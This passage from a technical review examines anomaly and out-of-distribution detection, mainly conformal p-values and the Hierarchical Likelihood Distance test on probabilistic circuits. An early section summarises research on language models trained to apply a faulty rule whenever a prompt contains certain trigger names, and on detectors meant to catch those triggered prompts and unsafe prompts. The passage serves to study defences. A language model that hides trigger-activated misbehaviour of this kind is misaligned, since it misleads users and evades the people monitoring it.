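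The circuit may also treat the 128 features as independent, however many layers it has. According to the paper, construction starts with one leaf per feature and then joins the leaves with layers of products and sums. In a smooth and decomposable circuit built this way, all nodes over the same features have the same value, the product of those features' leaves, because each sum averages identical children. If the software follows this description, the encoder must be responsible for nearly all the separation between facts and hallucinations.

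### Detectors trained without examples of the anomaly

Other recent work on hidden states uses only normal data for training, as is usual. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one set and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another. Their detectors learned from hidden states on easy questions with names from the first set. In the test, which used harder questions and new names from both sets, the detectors had to flag prompts whose names triggered the faulty rule.

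With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the density from a normalizing flow had a mean AUROC of 0.581. Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from the mean while allowing for the spread and correlation of the features, scored 0.741 on the hidden states and 0.737 on the flow's output. On addition problems, the flow's density scored 0.475, while Mahalanobis distance on the flow's output scored 0.994.

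Mahalanobis distance gives the same ranking as the exact density of a Gaussian, so this result is not evidence against exact likelihoods. Johnston and colleagues trained the flow on the original language model, before it had learned the faulty rules, but computed the mean and covariance for the distance from the trusted prompts. The flow's density therefore measured how unusual a hidden state was for the original model, when the detector needed to measure how unusual it was compared with the trusted prompts.

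Even the better scores were unreliable. Mahalanobis distance on the hidden states averaged 0.925 for addition but 0.513 for questions about which hemisphere a city is in. The Llama model had failed to learn the faulty rule for the hemisphere questions, so there was little to detect. But detection was also poor for judging the sentiment of a text, where the model had learned the rule.

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) reports similar tests for unsafe prompts on six families of language models, using about 206,000 safe examples per model. A one-class support vector machine reached AUROCs from 0.756 to 0.886, but at a false-alarm rate of 5% it caught only 19% to 69% of the unsafe prompts, depending on the model. The comparison also included Mahalanobis distance and Gaussian mixtures, neither of which beat the paper's own method by more than 0.025 on any model.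 These figures are well below PCNET's best, but the tasks are different, and PCNET learned from labelled anomalies.

In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained much larger density models of hidden states. These are diffusion models with up to 3.4 billion parameters, trained on one billion hidden states from ordinary web text. They model all 2,048 or 4,096 values of a hidden state directly, so no encoder discards information first. Each model defines a path from data to noise, so one could compute log-likelihoods as for the image features. Luo and colleagues used the models to steer and interpret language models, but did not report how well such likelihoods detect anomalies.

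## Statistical tests computed inside a circuit

A log-likelihood of −97 may be ordinary under one circuit and extremely low under another, depending on the number of variables, how many values each can take and, for continuous data, the units. Setting a threshold therefore requires knowing how the score varies among normal inputs. A p-value uses that information to put scores on a common scale. It is the chance that a normal input would have a score at least as unusual as that of the input under test. Flagging inputs whose valid p-values are at most 0.05 therefore causes false alarms on at most 5% of normal inputs. Dietterich and Zemicheal suggested a similar tail probability for incomplete records.

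### P-values from held-out data

The usual source of p-values is normal data kept out of training. A conformal p-value, the subject of *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021), ranks the test input x among n such reference inputs:

p = (1 + number of reference inputs with a likelihood no higher than p(x)) / (n + 1)

If 30 of a bank's 1,000 held-out transactions are at least as unlikely as a new transaction, the new transaction's p-value is 31/1,001, or about 0.03. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) explains that this method works with any score, as long as normal test inputs follow the same distribution as the reference data.

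*Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) stresses that the guarantee usually holds only on average over all the reference sets one might have collected. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the actual rate typically varies by about 0.7 percentage points between reference sets of 1,000 inputs, and by about 2 points between sets of 100.

Anomalies hidden in the reference data usually make the test too cautious, according to *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025). Suppose 100 of the bank's 1,000 transactions are undetected frauds with the lowest likelihoods. The 5% threshold then falls in the middle of the frauds, so the detector raises hardly any false alarms but misses about half of new frauds of the same kind. If the frauds instead have the highest likelihoods, as in the likelihood paradox, the threshold flags 50 of the 900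 honest transactions, or 5.6%, which is more than the intended 5%.

Calibration also can't repair a poor score. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 can have perfectly valid p-values and still give house numbers high ones.

A trained circuit defines a distribution, which can replace the held-out data as the reference. Some tail probabilities are easy to compute from the circuit. *Probabilistic Circuits for Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2024) shows that, for continuous variables, a circuit that computes densities can be converted to compute the probability that every variable is at or below a given value by changing only its leaves. With one variable, this probability is a p-value for unusually low readings, but with several it doesn't measure how unusual a combination is. Under two independent standard Gaussians, the points (3, 3) and (−3, −3) have the same density, but their cumulative probabilities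 are 0.997 and 0.000002.

### Membership Circuits

*Membership Circuits* (Wittelsbach et al., ICML 2026 workshop on hypothesis testing) tests one input at a time. According to Bhumika K and colleagues, it combines p-values from the circuit's nodes, from the bottom up, into a single value at the root. The *Membership Circuits* abstract reports that the resulting p-values are exact and efficient to compute, with formal guarantees for the hypothesis that an input belongs to the learned distribution. It mentions OOD experiments but gives no detection rates.

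Fisher's method is a standard way to combine p-values. It adds their logarithms and compares the total with its known distribution for independent tests. Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues used it in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* to combine the typicality test with a test based on the gradient of the likelihood, and found the combination more accurate overall. Two p-values of 0.09 combine into 0.047 if the tests are independent, but the combined value should still be 0.09 if both tests repeat the same evidence.

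Combining p-values is harder at sum nodes than at product nodes, where independence holds. Averaging the children's p-values using the node's weights can produce an invalid p-value, as it does in the circuit for the two warning lights. A record with both lights off is the least likely one in the first component, where its p-value is 0.01, and the most likely one in the second, where its p-value is 1. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.406. A record in which the lights disagree has a p-value of 0.19 in both components. So 51% of normal records have an average of 0.406 or less, but if the average were a valid p-value, at most 40.6% would. Any rule for combining p-values at sum nodes therefore needs its own proof of validity.

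Wittelsbach and colleagues also report that their method can detect when the learned circuit fails to capture the original dataset. P-values in general allow such a check. If a model is right, about 5% of new normal records have p-values of 0.05 or less, so a share of 20% would suggest that the model is wrong. The check requires real normal records, because samples from the circuit would pass it however badly the circuit fits.

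### The likelihood vector and its distance

Bhumika K and colleagues test whole batches instead of single inputs. They ask whether a batch comes from the circuit's distribution P or from some other distribution Q. An ordinary likelihood test uses only the value at the root. Their Hierarchical Likelihood Vector, L(x), lists the values at many nodes, each of which is the probability of the variables in that node's scope. The Hierarchical Likelihood Distance (HLD) compares the average vectors:

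d(P, Q) = ‖E_P[L(x)] − E_Q[L(x)]‖

The bars denote Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences. In practice, the average over the batch replaces E_Q[L(x)]. The method covers only discrete variables, for which every entry lies between 0 and 1.

The table shows it applied to the two warning lights, using the two leaves of the first component and the root. One batch comes from a machine with no power, so both lights are always off. In the other, exactly one light is on at a time, and each is on half the time.

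| | Leaf for A | Leaf for B | Root | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average under the circuit | 0.564 | 0.564 | 0.365 | |
| No power | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Lights disagree | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.29 |

A low-likelihood threshold can't isolate the power failure. The typicality test doesn't help either, since the average of −log p(x) is 1.11 for the failed machine and 1.15 for normal records. The leaves make the failure obvious because they record how often each light is on.

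Two different distributions can still have a distance of zero. If the lights became independent but each was on as often as before, the averages at both leaves would stay the same, and only the root's average would change, from 0.365 to 0.267. A test that used only leaves would miss the change.

### An exact mean and covariance, and an approximate threshold

Even a normal batch has an average that differs somewhat from the expected one, so the test needs to allow for chance. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the vector under the circuit and T is the number of records in the batch, the threshold is

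τ = √( Tr(Σ)/T + (z/T) √(2 Tr(Σ²)) )

where z is 1.645 for a 5% false-alarm rate. The first term is the average squared distance for normal batches, and the second allows for its variation.

A program can compute the mean and Σ exactly from the circuit, without held-out data. The expected value of a node is the sum, over all values of the variables in its scope, of the node's probability times the whole circuit's marginal probability. For the root of the warning-light circuit, this is 0.49² + 0.33² + 2 × 0.09² = 0.365. A large circuit has too many cases to list, so the program multiplies the two distributions into a new circuit and sums over it in a single pass. Each entry of Σ requires a product of three distributions.

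Multiplying circuits efficiently requires an extra condition, *structured decomposability*: all product nodes must divide the variables according to one common tree. A circuit over three lights, A, B and C, breaks this condition if one product node separates A from B and C while another separates B from A and C. When the condition holds, any two scopes are identical, nested or disjoint, which keeps the products manageable.

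For a circuit with N nodes, computing each mean takes time proportional to N² in the worst case, and computing each entry of Σ takes time proportional to N³. The vectors for the five tabular datasets had 65 to 305 entries, and a vector with 305 entries requires almost 47,000 different variances and covariances. This work happens once, after training, and testing a batch then takes one upward pass per record.

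For the warning lights, the threshold is 0.31 with batches of ten. The power failure easily exceeds it, but the disagreeing lights reach only 0.29, although a normal machine would produce ten disagreements in a row only about once in 28 million batches. The test misses this clear signal at the root because the distance weights every entry equally, so ordinary variation in the two leaves raises the threshold. The test would detect a batch of twelve disagreeing records. For a single record, the threshold is 0.98, which none of the four possible records reaches.

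The threshold is only approximate, because the formula assumes the squared distance follows a bell curve, but its actual upper tail is longer. At a nominal 5% level, the test flagged 5.9–6.7% of batches drawn from the circuit itself. At a nominal 1% level, it flagged about 3%, while the four competing tests stayed close to 1%. (The captions of the supplementary tables for the 1% level appear to be swapped, since the rates labelled as real data stay flat as batches grow.) Bhumika K and colleagues note that one can compute a more accurate threshold numerically from the same covariance matrix.

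### Detection on five tables

The main experiment used five tabular datasets, each with one class as normal and another as OOD, such as people with low and high incomes or healthy and faulty electric motors. It compared HLD with root likelihood, typicality, the dropout inference of Ventola and colleagues, and a kernel test, which measures how similar records are within and between two samples. The nominal false-alarm rate was 5%.

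| Test | Detection, single records | Detection, batches of 10 | Detection, batches of 100 | False alarms on circuit samples, batches of 1,000 | False alarms on real normal data, batches of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLD | 0.040 | 0.716 | 0.987 | 0.061 | 0.178 |
| Kernel test | 0.028 | 0.681 | 0.979 | 0.047 | 0.807 |
| Root likelihood | 0.090 | 0.276 | 0.542 | 0.051 | 0.446 |
| Typicality | 0.119 | 0.352 | 0.608 | 0.050 | 0.753 |
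| Dropout inference | 0.089 | 0.275 | 0.544 | 0.051 | 0.428 |

On single records, HLD did no better than chance, with a detection rate no higher than its false-alarm rate. It has an advantage only on batches of records, so it suits detecting a sensor that has drifted or a change in a bank's customers, not a single fraudulent payment.

The set-up handicapped the competing tests. Each compared the batch with a reference sample of the same size from the circuit, although drawing a much larger sample would have been easy. A reference of ten records adds about as much random error as a batch of ten, so a very large reference would help about as much as doubling the batch. Root likelihood would still have trailed with batches of ten, because it detected only 46% of OOD batches even when they held 50 records. The kernel test detected 89% at that size and might well have caught up with HLD.

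The averages also hide large differences between datasets. With batches of ten, HLD detected 98% of faulty-motor batches but only 12% of OOD batches from Connect-4, a dataset of board-game positions. The motor data supply 10 of the 21 pairs of classes, so they weigh heavily in any average over pairs.

### Which nodes carry the signal

Bhumika K and colleagues recommend combining leaves and sum nodes, which outperformed three other combinations. Their table of averages doesn't include results for leaves only, but averaging their results across datasets gives 0.577 for leaves only and 0.369 for leaves and sum nodes with batches of ten. With batches of 100, the figures are 0.979 and 0.918.

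This weakens the case for the hierarchy. Each leaf covers one variable, so a test that uses only leaves compares how often values occur in each column, but not how columns relate to each other. Checking each column's frequencies directly, without a circuit, might have worked as well on these datasets, but the study didn't include that baseline.

The 0.369 also conflicts with the 0.716 in the main results, although both supposedly come from the same combination of nodes. The largest discrepancy is on the motor data, where detection was 0.978 in one experiment and 0.122 in the other. On all four datasets with both sets of figures, the main results are closer to the results for leaves alone. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the size of HLD's advantage on small batches is uncertain.

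Adding product nodes reduced detection further. Bhumika K and colleagues don't explain why, but one possibility, as with the warning lights, is that extra entries can add more noise than signal. On wide tables, the root itself contributes very little to the distance between vectors. The average log-likelihood on the income data was −13.5, so a typical record has a root value of about 1 in 700,000, while the other entries are often above 0.1.

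### Calibration to the model and to the data

All five tests kept their false-alarm rates near 5% on samples from the circuit, whatever the batch size. On real normal data, the rates rose as batches grew. HLD's rate was 6.5% with batches of ten, 8.6% with 100 and 17.8% with 1,000. The last figure seems slightly too low, because HLD's rates on four of the five datasets were 7.7%, 22.5%, 25.3% and 35.1%, which would average 18.1% over all five even if the fifth had no false alarms. HLD had the lowest rate of the five tests on each of those four datasets.

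The rise occurs because the test checks whether a batch comes from the circuit's distribution rather than the real one. The threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, while the distance between the two distributions stays the same, so with a large enough batch the test detects any error in the circuit that changes the average vector. Suppose both warning lights of a healthy machine are on in 51% of records and both are off in 31%, while the circuit assigns these cases probabilities of 49% and 33%. For batches of about 1,200 records or more, the expected squared distance exceeds the squared threshold, and the test usually reports the healthy machine as OOD.

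Images of handwritten digits show the same effect on a larger scale. With MNIST reduced to 7 by 7 pixels, HLD raised false alarms on 17.8% of real batches of 1,000 images. At the full 28 by 28 pixels, its false-alarm rate was 82.3%, and the other tests' rates ranged from 86% to 99.5%. HLD's rate was still only 6.1% on samples from the circuit. Those samples had broken, noisy strokes, so the circuit had clearly not learned the digits well. Small batches hid the misfit, and with ten full-size images in each, HLD detected 99.6% of OOD batches and raised false alarms on 6.6% of normal ones.

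When a model fits badly, a test can even flag normal data more often than OOD data. On Connect-4, the root likelihood test with batches of 1,000 flagged 76% of normal batches but only 34% of OOD ones. The spread of the results suggests that it nearly always detected one of the three OOD classes and almost never detected the other two. For those two, the average likelihood presumably happened to be close to the circuit's expected value, while the average for real normal data was not.

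*On the Robustness of Kernel Goodness-of-Fit Tests* (Liu and Briol, 2024) discusses this problem for statistical tests in general. Every model is wrong in some respect, so a test for exact fit will always reject it once the sample is large enough. Liu and Briol propose testing whether the data come from a distribution within a chosen distance of the model. HLD could use a similar margin, but choosing one requires held-out data to measure how far normal data lie from the circuit, and HLD aims to do without such data.

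When held-out normal data exist, one can calibrate the HLD score on real batches instead of using the formula. Reaching a conformal p-value of 0.05 takes at least 19 reference batches, or 19,000 normal records if each batch has 1,000 and none overlap. That is slightly more than the 18,578 records the study held out for the larger class of its income data. Calculating the threshold from the circuit is therefore most useful when normal data are scarce or no longer available, but then nobody can check how well the circuit fits.

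### Locating the variables that changed

The squared distance is a sum with one term per node, so an analyst can see which nodes contributed most to an alarm. Bhumika K and colleagues rank nodes by the absolute difference between the batch average and the expected value, then look at the variables in the scopes of the top-ranked nodes. In the power failure, each leaf differs by 0.464 and the root by 0.035, which correctly indicates that the lights changed individually. When the lights disagree, the root differs by 0.275 and each leaf by 0.064, so the change is mainly in the combination of the lights' states.

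They demonstrated this on a few pairs of digits. When zeros were normal and the batch contained eights, the top-ranked scopes lay around the centre of the image, where an eight has a stroke that a zero lacks. When it contained sixes, they lay around the centre and upper right. They didn't measure how often the ranking finds the right variables, whereas Lüdtke and colleagues did so for explanations of single records. Bhumika K and colleagues call the rankings cues, not causal explanations, because scopes can be nested and the same change can affect many nodes. Nodes with few variables also tend to rank higher, because nodes that cover many usually have values too close to zero to differ much.
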